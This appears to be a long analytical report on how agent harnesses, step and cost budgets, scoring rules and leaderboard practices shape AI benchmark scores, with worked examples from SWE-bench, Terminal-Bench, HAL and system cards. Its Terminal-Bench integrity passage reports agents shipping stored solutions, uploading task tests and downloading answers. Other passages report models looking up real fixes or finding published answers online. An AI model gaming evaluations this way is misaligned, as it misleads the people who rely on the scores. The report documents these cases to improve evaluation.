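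Liu and Han calculated costs in three harnesses, Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, using list prices and pricing cached text separately. Moving from the cheapest harness to the most expensive raised the cost of Claude Opus 5.5 by about 8% and multiplied the cost of GLM-5.3-Flash by three to four. GLM-5.3-Flash passed 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, which is not a detectable difference, but the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

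A harness that sends shorter instructions can still use more tokens overall. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends 800. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, Claude Code needed 104 steps and mini-SWE-agent needed 141. Mini-SWE-agent's history grew with each step, and it used the most tokens.

Liu and Han also reran the same model in the same harness, which most comparisons don't do. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness typically changed the result of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with nothing changed. Changing the model changed the result of 26%.

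Even with many tasks, a single run can suggest a harness effect that combined runs don't support. On the first run of 445 easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. On the second run, it scored 3.4 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs combined, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

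### How the line-up changes the shares

Yao and colleagues tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general tasks, such as cleaning sales data or reviewing expense claims, with one attempt at each. Their main metric is a mean score with partial credit. Each task has three to seven parts, and the agent earns credit for a part only if it passes all of that part's checks. If it breaks a safety rule, for example by disclosing sensitive data, it scores zero on the whole task.

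For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B they were 39.2 points apart, with 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. One reason is that Qwen called a file-reading tool that Goose doesn't offer, whereas other models read text files through Goose's shell. (A larger figure from an earlier version of this study, 23.8 points between six harnesses, is still in circulation. In the current version, the seven harnesses' average scores lie within 6.6 points of each other.)

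Since every model ran in every harness, we can leave some out and recompute the shares. We calculated the figures below from the published scores; the paper does not report them. Each model-harness pair ran only once, so the last column combines the interaction with run-to-run error.

| Models and harnesses included | Model | Harness | Interaction and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten models and seven harnesses | 51% | 11% | 38% |
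| Without Qwen3.8-27B | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| Without Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Without both models and the harness Nanobot | 45% | 5% | 51% |

Removing Qwen shrinks the interaction because much of it came from Qwen's low scores in Goose and Nanobot. Gemma scored well below the remaining models in six of the seven harnesses, so removing it leaves models with much more similar scores. The ratio of the model's share to the harness's share falls from about six to about one. The eight models left score similarly, as did the models in the study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues.

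Removing Nanobot then raises the ratio to about ten. Nanobot, which its developers call an ultra-lightweight assistant, had the lowest average score of the seven harnesses. The other six have very similar averages, though individual models still score higher in some than in others. Kimi K3, for instance, scored 60.0 in Claude Code and 69.5 in OpenCode. Leaving out two models and one harness from the same published scores was enough to produce ratios from one to ten.

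A small harness can still perform well. mini-SWE-agent has only one tool, yet Liu and Han found that its average score over four models was within 2 points of Claude Code's. The deliberately bare harness that Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested scored 10 points below their fullest version, but probably more because it lacked error handling than because it was simple.

A good harness can also score poorly because the evaluator connected it badly to the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. An evaluator who used only the minimal connection would have attributed that gap of more than 50 points to the harness's design.

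The choice of metric affects the measured gap between harnesses even within one study. With GLM-5.3, OpenCode's mean score was 1.8 points above Codex's, but OpenCode earned full credit on 35.8% of tasks and Codex on 22.3%, a difference of 13.5 points. A company that can finish partly done work by hand might have little reason to prefer OpenCode, while one that needs finished work would have a strong reason.

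### Whether the agent answers at all

Much of the difference in scores between harnesses may come from runs that end without an answer. Wang and colleagues examined this on the calculation and patient-history tasks. For each model, they compared how often the agent gave an answer the scorer could read in each harness, then compared scores on only the questions the agent had answered in all five.

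In nine of the ten combinations of model and task type, harnesses differed more in how often the agent answered than in how well it answered. Answer rates differed by up to 54 percentage points. On the questions that the agent answered under every harness, scores differed by 0.02 to 0.06 out of 1 in eight of the ten combinations. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced an answer.

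More answers didn't always mean a higher score. When the group recounted the calculation answers under increasing time limits, the gap in answer rates between harnesses narrowed from 0.49 to 0.29, but the gap in scores stayed between 0.04 and 0.05. Even the best pair scored only 0.16 on these tasks, so most extra answers probably added little to the score. Answering more often should raise scores more on tasks the model usually gets right.

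The rule for where an answer must appear can also change the result. Agents were supposed to write their answers to a file, but on the patient histories 17% of answers appeared only in the final message. The group accepted answers in either place. Counting only the files would have lowered Nemotron's range of scores across the harnesses from 0.55–0.71 to 0.20–0.43, and a different harness would have led for Gemma4-26B-A4B.

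The largest well-measured gap in the study by Liu and Han seems to have a similar cause. On the 445 easier coding tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. Its responses sometimes hit the limit on output length. When this happened, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode ended the run, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With a higher limit, passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, which supports the explanation, though the increase was not statistically significant.

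Such failures are part of what a customer gets, so they belong in the score of the whole agent system. But they are weak evidence of how well the model reasons, and a developer can often fix them by changing one setting. If evaluators report the answer rate beside the score, readers can see which kind of problem a harness has.

### Do stronger models depend less on their harness?

The best evidence that stronger models are less affected by the choice of harness comes from Yao and colleagues, who found a rank correlation of −0.76 between a model's average score and how much its score varied between harnesses (−0.67 without Qwen). Strong models may be better at coping with awkward tools, as the models other than Qwen were when they used Goose's shell to read files.

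Part of this correlation is arithmetic, though, because a model that scores very poorly in one harness gets both a lower average and a wider spread. Qwen averaged 52.8 over all seven harnesses, the lowest of the ten models, but 61.9 without Goose and Nanobot, which puts it above Gemma. Its average is therefore low partly because its performance depends on the harness.

The pattern also weakens when only tasks with full credit count. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score, and that score varied little between harnesses, but the model earned full credit on 23.0% of tasks in Claude Code and 32.1% in Hermes.

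Liu and Han found very small differences between harnesses for a stronger model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the easier tasks it scored between 93.1% and 95.1%, but scores that high have little room to vary. The hard tasks are better evidence, although 45 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

Other tests of strong models point the other way. In *Zero2Repo (2026)*, a benchmark in which agents build software projects from scratch, GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of 17 tasks in one harness and 12 in another, while Claude Opus 5.5 solved 14 and 11. Each three-task gap is almost 18 percentage points, but each figure comes from a single run. Even if a model's results differed on only three tasks, all solved in the higher-scoring harness, two equally good harnesses would produce a split that uneven a quarter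 of the time. The benchmark also counts a task as solved only if every hidden test passes, and many failed attempts came very close, so a small error can decide whether a task counts as solved.

An average can also hide large effects that cancel out. Arjmandi ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private coding tasks in Anthropic's own harness and in deepagents, which works with models from several developers. The overall scores were close, at 48.8% and 50.0%, but Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower on the 61 tasks from real software projects and 23.7 points higher on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, so it needs to be tested again before anyone relies on it. GPT-5.5's overall scores were also close, at 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents.

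Astra is still the clearest counterexample. It scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the one that preserved more of its earlier work. Stronger models seem to cope better with unfamiliar tools or unclear error messages, but they can't restore information that the harness has removed. That would explain why Opus 5.5's score hardly changed across three well-developed coding harnesses, while Astra gained 36 points when the harness handled its history differently.

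### Judging the next ratio

Readers can check any published ratio by recalculating it without the most extreme model, then without the most extreme harness. If it changes as much as it did for Harness-Bench, the ratio mainly reflects which models and harnesses the study included, and is useful only for choosing between similar ones. The same limit applies to a ratio published without the full table of scores, because nobody outside the study can make the check. Differences between harnesses should also be larger than differences between reruns on the outcome the reader cares about, such as pass rate, finished work or cost.

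By this standard, the 5.2 figure from *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* is good evidence that a better harness won't usually make a weak model perform like a strong one, but it gives little support for ignoring the harness when choosing between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

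## Reading a leaderboard: what each entry ranks

Readers usually see a score as one row on a leaderboard, and few ever see a full grid of models and harnesses. To understand what the row ranks, they need to know whether it represents a model or a model-harness pair, who ran the test, whether every entry had the same harness and budget, what outsiders can inspect, and how the result was checked. Operators put this information in many places, including column headings, menus, footnotes and row shading.

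### What each operator fixes, and why

The leaderboard for the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified has two views, which readers switch between with an "Agent" menu. The full leaderboard compares whole systems, from simple agent loops to products that generate several solutions and review them. Bash Only, which began as a separate leaderboard, is now the default view. It ranks models that the SWE-bench team ran in mini-SWE-agent, with a shell and no other tools. The team explains that it originally wanted to evaluate language models, but the top entries had come to use a wide variety of harnesses.

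The full leaderboard accepts outside submissions. According to *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), entrants didn't have to disclose how they obtained their results. A mark shows which runs the SWE-bench team performed or directly checked, so readers should treat an unmarked score as the submitter's claim.

Terminal-Bench names the harness and the model in separate columns, and one model can appear several times. Its team built a harness, Terminus, because some harnesses, such as Claude Code, didn't support other developers' models. Terminal-Bench describes Terminus as intentionally simple, to avoid favouring any one model. In 2025, Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* recommended Terminus to anyone evaluating a model rather than an agent.

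Outside teams can submit their own harnesses, and some have broken the rules. Entrants must keep the default time limits because, according to Terminal-Bench (2025), a leaderboard is useful only if it evaluates every entry equally. The company OpenBlock changed those limits for its agent, OB-1, then resubmitted with the correct ones and returned to first place. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes more serious cases. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside OB-1. QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, uploaded each task's tests during setup, which QuantFlow called an accident. ForgeCode's agent sometimes downloaded a solution from the internet and put it in the notes file it writes at the start of a run.

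The Terminal-Bench team removed OB-1 and Pilot and rescored ForgeCode's affected attempts as zero. For version 2.0, the team began requiring full records of all passing attempts and announced that an AI judge would examine them. For version 2.1, a team member ran the evaluations and verified the results.

Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* ranks 25 models by name and explains the harness and budget in notes below the table. Models marked with an asterisk ran in mini-SWE-agent, and the others ran in SWE-Agent, an earlier coding harness with its own editing commands. Models in greyed-out rows had a cost cap and a limit of 50 turns, while the rest had no cost cap and a limit of 250 turns. An earlier table, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, showed the harness more clearly because each row named both the harness and the model, as in "SWE-Agent + claude-4-5-Sonnet".

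The budget can affect scores a great deal. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's original tests, which allowed 50 turns and $2 per task. A table now lists the model at 41.78%, although the text above it still gives the older figure. According to Scale's project notes, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, the original limits were holding models back. The table also labels GPT-5 "High", so a change in reasoning effort may account for part of the 18-point rise. GPT-5.2, a newer model, is six places below GPT-5 with 29.94%, and readers should check whether its row is grey before deciding that it is worse.

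Test Writing, one of Scale's newer *SWE Atlas* coding leaderboards, gives agents 90 tasks that involve writing missing tests for real software projects. An attempt passes only if the new tests succeed on working code, fail once Scale removes the relevant code, and cover every required case on an expert's checklist. Language models do part of the grading.

Epoch AI's benchmarking hub includes both results from its own runs and results copied from elsewhere. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks with fixed token limits, using its own simple harness unless it specifies another. For Terminal-Bench, it copies results from the version 2.0 leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* page charts every run, but its leaderboard and model pages show only the result from each model's highest-scoring harness.

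Other sites publish Terminal-Bench scores. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists the harness in every row, and on 1 October 2026 its top three models had all run in Terminus 2: Claude Opus 5.5 (87.64%), GPT-6 Astra (87.27%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (85.77%). Artificial Analysis's introduction to its Terminal-Bench 4.0 ranking gives only model names and effort settings, so readers need to find the harness before they compare its top score, 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with one from another site.

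### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), based at Princeton, varies the model, the harness and the benchmark. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) reported 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They built HAL partly because fair comparisons were rare. Others had tested four or more of the models in the same harness on only two of the nine benchmarks.

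Kapoor and colleagues use "harness" for the software that launches the tests and "scaffold" for the software around the model, so their "standardized harness" doesn't mean that every model had the same tools and prompts.

To enter an agent, a developer wraps it in one Python function that receives a task and returns an answer. HAL starts the machines, records every call to the model and adds up the cost. Most harnesses were specialised for one benchmark, but HAL also tested a general-purpose harness on three benchmarks. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a subset of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose harness was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

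HAL also publishes its logs, encrypted, with instructions for decrypting them. The group searched them with a language model and found two problems that no one would have seen from the scores alone. A harness in TAU-bench's official code contained examples from the test, so the group removed that harness's results. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, there were eight cases in which an agent had found the published answer online.

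Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, so two leaderboard entries that list the same model may be for different versions of it.

The table shows what a reader can establish about the main leaderboards as they stood in late 2026.

| Leaderboard | What a row ranks | Who ran or checked it | Harness and budget | What readers can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
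| SWE-bench Verified, Bash Only | Model | SWE-bench team | mini-SWE-agent, with one configuration per version | Configuration and instructions for rerunning it |
| SWE-bench Verified, all agents | Whole system | Outside submitters, with a mark where the team ran or checked the result | Chosen by the submitter | Depends on the submitter |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Model-harness pair | Terminal-Bench team | Several harnesses, five attempts per task | Commands for rerunning an entry |
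| HAL, CORE-Bench Hard | Model-harness pair | HAL team, which also reproduces outside entries | Several harnesses, with the cost of each run | Encrypted logs and a way to decrypt them |
| Scale, SWE-Bench Pro | Model, with the harness in a footnote | Scale | Two harnesses, 50 or 250 turns | Code and data |
| Scale, SWE Atlas | Model in a stated harness | Scale | mini-SWE-agent with 250 or 500 steps, and others such as Codex | Code and data |
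| Epoch AI, SWE-bench Verified | Model, usually in Epoch AI's harness | Epoch AI | Fixed token limits within a version | Prompts, logs and a list of changes |
| Epoch AI, Terminal-Bench | Each model's best pair | Terminal-Bench's 2.0 leaderboard | Varies by row | Chart of every run |

### Filtering a mixed leaderboard

A chart with one bar per model hides the harness, and if it shows each model's best score, neighbouring bars may come from different harnesses. The 13 entries on Terminal-Bench's 2.1 leaderboard show how much this matters. Six models ran in both their developer's harness and Terminus 2:

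| Model | Native harness | Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% |

On a chart of each model's best score, GPT-5.5 would come first, 0.3 points ahead of Fable 5. Among Terminus 2 entries alone, Fable 5 leads by 2.2 points. Both gaps are within the margins of error, so neither comparison shows which model is better.

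The chart is more misleading about Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro. It would show Opus leading by 4.5 points, but with Opus running in Claude Code and Gemini in Terminus 2. The lead shrinks to 0.2 points when both models run in Terminus 2, and grows to 12.6 when each runs in its native harness. The 12.6-point lead matters more to a buyer of the finished products, while the 0.2-point lead matters more to a company with its own harness.

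Even the order of Google's two models depends on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads Gemini 3 Pro by 4.4 points in Gemini CLI and trails it by 4.1 in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so this reversal may be noise.

Filtering by harness also removes any model that has no run in the selected harness. The thirteenth entry, GLM 5.1 in Claude Code, scores 58.7% and disappears when the reader selects Terminus 2. If the reader selects Claude Code instead, GLM 5.1 is 11 points behind Opus 4.7, but Anthropic built that harness for Claude.

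On Scale's SWE-Bench Pro, the five models marked with an asterisk hold the top five places. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.90%, six points above Opus 4.5, but it ran in mini-SWE-agent while Opus 4.5 ran in SWE-Agent. Readers who saw only a chart of scores over time might credit the newer model with the whole gain. Comparing only the models with an asterisk leaves a short ranking, but all five ran in the same harness.

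### How CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%

On CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives the code and data behind a scientific paper and has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. HAL's standard harness for these tasks, CORE-Agent, includes instructions written specifically for them. In November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, below the 51% the older Opus 4.1 had reached.

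Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the HAL team, then ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and got a far higher score. HAL spent three days validating his results. Sayash Kapoor, one of HAL's leaders, published them that December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. These are the scores before any correction to the marking:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
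| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 trails Opus 4.1 by 9 points in CORE-Agent and leads it by 36 in Claude Code. It was also cheaper in Claude Code, at $87 for the whole benchmark compared with $169.

The percentages are based on 45 tasks, with one run for each pair of model and harness. Opus 4.5 solved 16 more tasks after changing harness, which is very unlikely to be luck, while Opus 4.1 solved only four fewer, which could be. HAL's results page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, labels the two Sonnet runs in CORE-Agent as high reasoning effort but doesn't label the Claude Code runs that way, so the two Sonnet comparisons may involve a change of effort as well as harness.

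HAL then found errors in its scoring. To allow for small variations, the scorer accepted answers within a range that HAL had calculated from its own three runs. Where those runs gave identical results, the range was a single value, so even a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other questions had more than one reasonable interpretation. HAL accepted Opus 4.5's answers on eight affected tasks and dropped a ninth because its data was no longer online.

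These corrections raised the score from 78% to 95%, or 42 of the remaining 44 tasks. That is seven more than the original 35, so the agent had presumably already passed one of the eight. According to Kapoor, such errors were much less apparent when the benchmark was new and the best agents scored about 20%. Wrongly rejecting good answers has little visible effect on scores until agents can produce them.

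Of the rise from 42% to 95%, 36 points therefore came from changing the harness and about 18 from changing the marking. HAL gives a hand-checked score only for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, so the 95% can't be compared with the other rows, where the scorer may also have rejected correct answers.

Kapoor offers two possible explanations for the effect of the harness. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may help weaker models and hinder stronger ones. Sonnet 4 doesn't fit either explanation well. It predates the 4.5 models and scored lowest of the four in CORE-Agent, yet it gained 13 points in Claude Code. That gain is only six tasks, so it isn't strong evidence against either explanation. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would test the second explanation more directly.

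HAL had assumed that models and harnesses were only loosely coupled, so one harness could serve every model. After this result, HAL began considering choosing harnesses that suit particular models and asking outsiders to suggest good ones.

HAL called CORE-Bench solved because one model had nearly completed it in one harness. The best score any model had reached in another harness, CORE-Agent, was still 51%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) introduces two successors to the benchmark, a corrected version and a set of 19 tasks from physics, engineering, economics and computer science.

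The result is also easy to miss on HAL's own site, which splits the model's scores between two pages. One, *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*, lists 42.22% with CORE-Agent and 33.33% with the general-purpose harness. The other, *Claude Opus 4.5*, lists only the 77.78% with Claude Code.

### When a fixed harness changes

Scores on a leaderboard can stop being comparable over time, even if every model uses the same harness. On 28 July 2026, Scale Labs raised mini-SWE-agent's limit on SWE Atlas from 250 steps to 500 for newer models, such as Muse Spark and GLM 5.2. Scale wanted to give them more room to explore and said it would keep using the higher limit.

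The harness has the same name on both sides of the change, but a newer model can now finish work that would previously have been cut off. Using the notation for a benchmark score, the gap between a new model and an old one is

*B*(*M*_new, *H*; 500) − *B*(*M*_old, *H*; 250) = [*B*(*M*_new, *H*; 250) − *B*(*M*_old, *H*; 250)] + [*B*(*M*_new, *H*; 500) − *B*(*M*_new, *H*; 250)]

The first bracket is the difference between the models' scores under the old step limit. The second is the new model's gain from the extra steps, which a leaderboard reader would wrongly credit to a better model.

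Suppose an old model passes 32 of the 90 Test Writing tasks with a limit of 250 steps, and a new one passes 36 with a limit of 500. The leaderboard would show 35.6% and 40.0%. If six of the new model's passes took more than 250 steps, it would have passed about 30 tasks under the old limit and ranked below the old model.

Raising the limit was still a reasonable decision. If many newer models were running out of steps, their scores under a 250-step limit would partly reflect the limit. Scale could restore the comparison by rerunning the older models with 500 steps. It could also use less compute by counting every pass in the new logs that took more than 250 steps as a failure. This gives a fair estimate of the newer models' 250-step scores as long as they didn't know their limit and pace themselves accordingly.

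Scale had noticed frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 looking up the real projects' fixes, so the July update also changed the task dataset to prevent this. Extra steps tend to raise scores and blocking these lookups tends to lower them, so without reruns readers can't tell whether the update overall favoured newer or older models.

When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified harness in February 2026, it also changed the test environments and token limits, and scores rose significantly. It retested key models and set its chart to show only results from the new version by default. But older models that it didn't retest disappear from the default view.

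SWE-bench uses version numbers to distinguish setups of the mini-SWE-agent harness, and it warns that scores from versions 1 and 2 aren't necessarily comparable. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, whereas version 2 uses the model's tool-calling interface. The team also stopped using a temperature of zero (temperature controls how random a model's output is). A description of a score is therefore incomplete if it names mini-SWE-agent without the version.

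Terminal-Bench has the most explicit rule for when old scores can be reused. A change in the first part of a version number means evaluators must rerun the agents, a change in the second means they only need to regrade the old runs, and a change in the third means they can reuse the old scores. Version 4.0 followed 3.0 directly because it changed the time and computing resources, fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. The team chose the new time limit of eight hours per task by testing with ample spare resources and finding a level that didn't affect the results. Under Terminal-Bench's versioning rule, the July changes to SWE Atlas would have required a rerun.

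The rule covers changes to the benchmark, but developers also update native harnesses on their own schedules. Two runs of the same model on Terminal-Bench 4.0 could use different releases of Claude Code under the same benchmark version. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 table dates each entry, which helps a reader work out which release was current, but the harness's version number would show which one was used.

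## Reporting a score in a system card: what to disclose

Developers usually run the first tests of a new model themselves. They publish the scores on a launch page and in a system card, a document that covers the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both explain a good deal about how they got their scores. But the explanations are scattered across table headings, footnotes and separate documents, and they are much fuller for some benchmarks than for others.

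### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI compares the model with up to five others on each benchmark. A note under the tables covers every row. Each score is the highest at any effort setting, and OpenAI tested its own models in its research environment or through its API, where prompts and tools may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT. Row labels, footnotes and the main text add details for particular tests, including these five:

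| Benchmark | Astra's score | What OpenAI adds about the run | Source of the rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | Nothing | Not stated |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% | Version, offline tasks and partial credit, in the row's label | The benchmark's authors ran Claude (footnote) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | OpenAI's own harness, with two settings changed (footnote) | Not stated |
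| FrontierCode 1.1 Extended (coding) | 64.5% | An extra instruction, quoted in full (footnote) | Not stated |
| ExploitGym (attacking known software flaws) | 42.4% | No production safeguards (main text) and no six-hour limit (footnote) | Not stated |

None of the five entries gives a token budget or a number of attempts. OpenAI may, for example, have used a benchmark's default setup and seen no need to mention it. But the number of attempts can matter a lot. OpenAI does report it for SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, on which Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

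A footnote can change what a score means. On a set of recent browser vulnerabilities, OpenAI's table gives Astra 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%, a ratio of about seven. OpenAI explains in a footnote that Sol's score is an artefact of the benchmark's 300-turn limit, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that score lowers the ratio to about three and a half. Readers who copy the row without the footnote will repeat the larger ratio.

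Similarly, in the ARC-AGI-3 row, the footnote on Astra's 99.9% names OpenAI's harness, but the scores for Sol and Claude Opus 5, which match ARC Prize's Standard results, have no footnote. On FrontierCode, only Astra's scores have the footnote about the extra instruction. If Sol ran without the instruction, some of Astra's 3.9-point lead over Sol may come from the prompt.

A single column heading can cover several systems. Under "Claude Fable 5.1", the ExploitGym score comes from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. On a health benchmark in the same column, Claude Opus 5 answered whenever Anthropic's safeguards stopped Fable from answering. OpenAI explains both in footnotes. Both are reasonable ways to get a score, but neither score measures the product most customers would use under that name.

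### Scores that developers copy or rerun

Anthropic has sometimes tested a rival's model itself. OpenAI reported 88.0% for GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026). In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported about 81% to 83% for GPT-5.5 using mini-SWE-agent, the harness it had used for its own models. Fable 5 scored 84.3% in the same harness, so GPT-5.5 leads by 3.7 points on OpenAI's figure but trails slightly on Anthropic's.

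Anthropic also disclosed that safety refusals interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, which then continued with Claude Opus 4.8. The 84.3% reported for Fable 5 is therefore a score for both models. Naming only the harness in a system card would not disclose this.

When developers copy a score, they can leave out the harness. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 scientific research tasks, lists the harness beside each model: Claude Opus 5 scored 30.0% in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4% in Codex and Claude Fable 5 21.4% in Claude Code. OpenAI's launch table gives the same three scores without the harnesses. The table also gives 64.6% for Astra and 52.6% for Fable 5.1, which the leaderboard doesn't list.

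The two new scores seem to have come from a different set of runs. All nine scores on the leaderboard are consistent with three attempts at each of 70 tasks. For example, 47 successes in 210 attempts is 22.4%. No number of successes in 210 attempts gives 64.6% or 52.6%, but five attempts per task could give either. More attempts only make an average more precise, but readers can't assume that everything else stayed the same.

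### Terminal-Bench 4.0: 57.9% and 60%

OpenAI published its scores for Terminal-Bench 4.0 in early September 2026. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) reports the scores that Anthropic published later that month with Claude Opus 5.5:

| Model | OpenAI's table | Anthropic's table |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not yet released | 66.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 57.9% |
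| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.6% | 52.3% |

Anthropic and OpenAI report the same score for Astra, which two separate tests would rarely produce. Anthropic probably copied OpenAI's figure, or both companies took it from a common source such as the benchmark's leaderboard. Their figures for Opus 5 differ slightly, so they can't come from the same calculation.

Artificial Analysis ran Astra itself and got 60%. Neither Artificial Analysis, in its introduction to the ranking, nor OpenAI, in its table, names a harness, so a reader can't tell whether they used the same one. Li and colleagues tested Astra on 63 of the benchmark's tasks and got 60.3% in PI and 49.2% in OpenHands. The fact that the PI score is very close to 60% is not evidence that Artificial Analysis used PI.

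The number of attempts is easier to work out. The benchmark has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*, so five attempts at each would make 330. Astra's 57.9% matches 191 successes out of 330, and Opus 5.5's 66.4% matches 219. Every other score in the two companies' tables, including three that OpenAI gives for other models, also matches a whole number of successes out of 330, except the two figures for Opus 5. Only about a third of percentages given to one decimal place would match by chance.

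If every attempt were an independent coin toss, each score would have a standard error of about 2.7 points. Rerunning the test would change a score less than this suggests, because an agent solves some tasks every time and others never. But the 2.1 points between 57.9% and 60% amount to only seven attempts, so chance may well explain the gap without any difference in harness.

Reruns alone would not easily explain Opus 5.5's 8.5-point lead over Astra, but a change of harness could, since Astra's scores in PI and OpenHands were 11 points apart. A different selection of similar tasks might also remove the lead, because the standard error of the gap would be nearly 6 points if the two agents disagreed on 15 of the 66 tasks.

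OpenAI's rule of reporting the best score at any effort adds a small upward bias. If a model had six effort settings and performed equally well at all of them, the best of the six scores would be about 1.3 standard errors too high on average, which is at most 3.4 points here. The actual bias is probably smaller, because some settings are better than others. OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing the score at every setting, as ARC Prize did for Astra. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* includes charts of how performance changes with effort.

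Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by 10.6 points on this benchmark, but according to Mynavi News, Anthropic also cautioned that the two models differ less in actual use than their scores suggest. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the new model as performing at Fable 5.1's level on most work.

### OSWorld 2.0: 72.6% and 20.6%

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can carry out tasks on a computer. The benchmark's paper reports a score of 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra. The two scores are not comparable, because the paper's score counts only tasks that the agent completed in full, while OpenAI's includes partial credit.

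A better idea of the effect of partial credit comes from a second score for Opus 4.8. MarkTechPost's *Meet the New Claude Opus 5* gives Anthropic's own figure for the older model as 55.7%. If both scores described the same runs, the model would have completed 20.6% of tasks and earned an average of *x* on the rest, where

0.206 + 0.794*x* = 0.557

This gives *x* ≈ 0.44, so Opus 4.8 would have done a little under half the work on the tasks it didn't finish. That is plausible, but the runs may also have differed in harness, effort or tasks. OpenAI mentions in a footnote that Anthropic used modified tasks and grading for OSWorld 2.0 in its Fable 5.1 system card.

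OpenAI's own table has a much closer comparison. Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, also with partial credit, on the same offline tasks, a subset that works without internet access. That is 2.4 points below Astra. The benchmark's creators ran Claude with the official settings, so OpenAI didn't choose Claude's harness. But OpenAI ran Astra itself and doesn't say whether it used the same harness.

Both ways of scoring are valid, and a developer that has graded every part of a task already has the data for both scores. It could report both with almost no extra work.

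### A specimen card

The Harness Card that Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose would put this sort of information in one place. It has seven layers, and the developer fills in the settings for each. The group provides an example for the fullest of its three harnesses, *H*₃. The specimen below uses those settings with GPT-5.4's results:

| Layer | What to disclose | GPT-5.4 in *H*₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | Where the agent runs, file and network access, time and step limits | Docker containers; 50 steps; 120 seconds per step |
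| Tools | Tools available, their descriptions, error messages | Only the tools relevant to the task; short descriptions; errors in a standard format |
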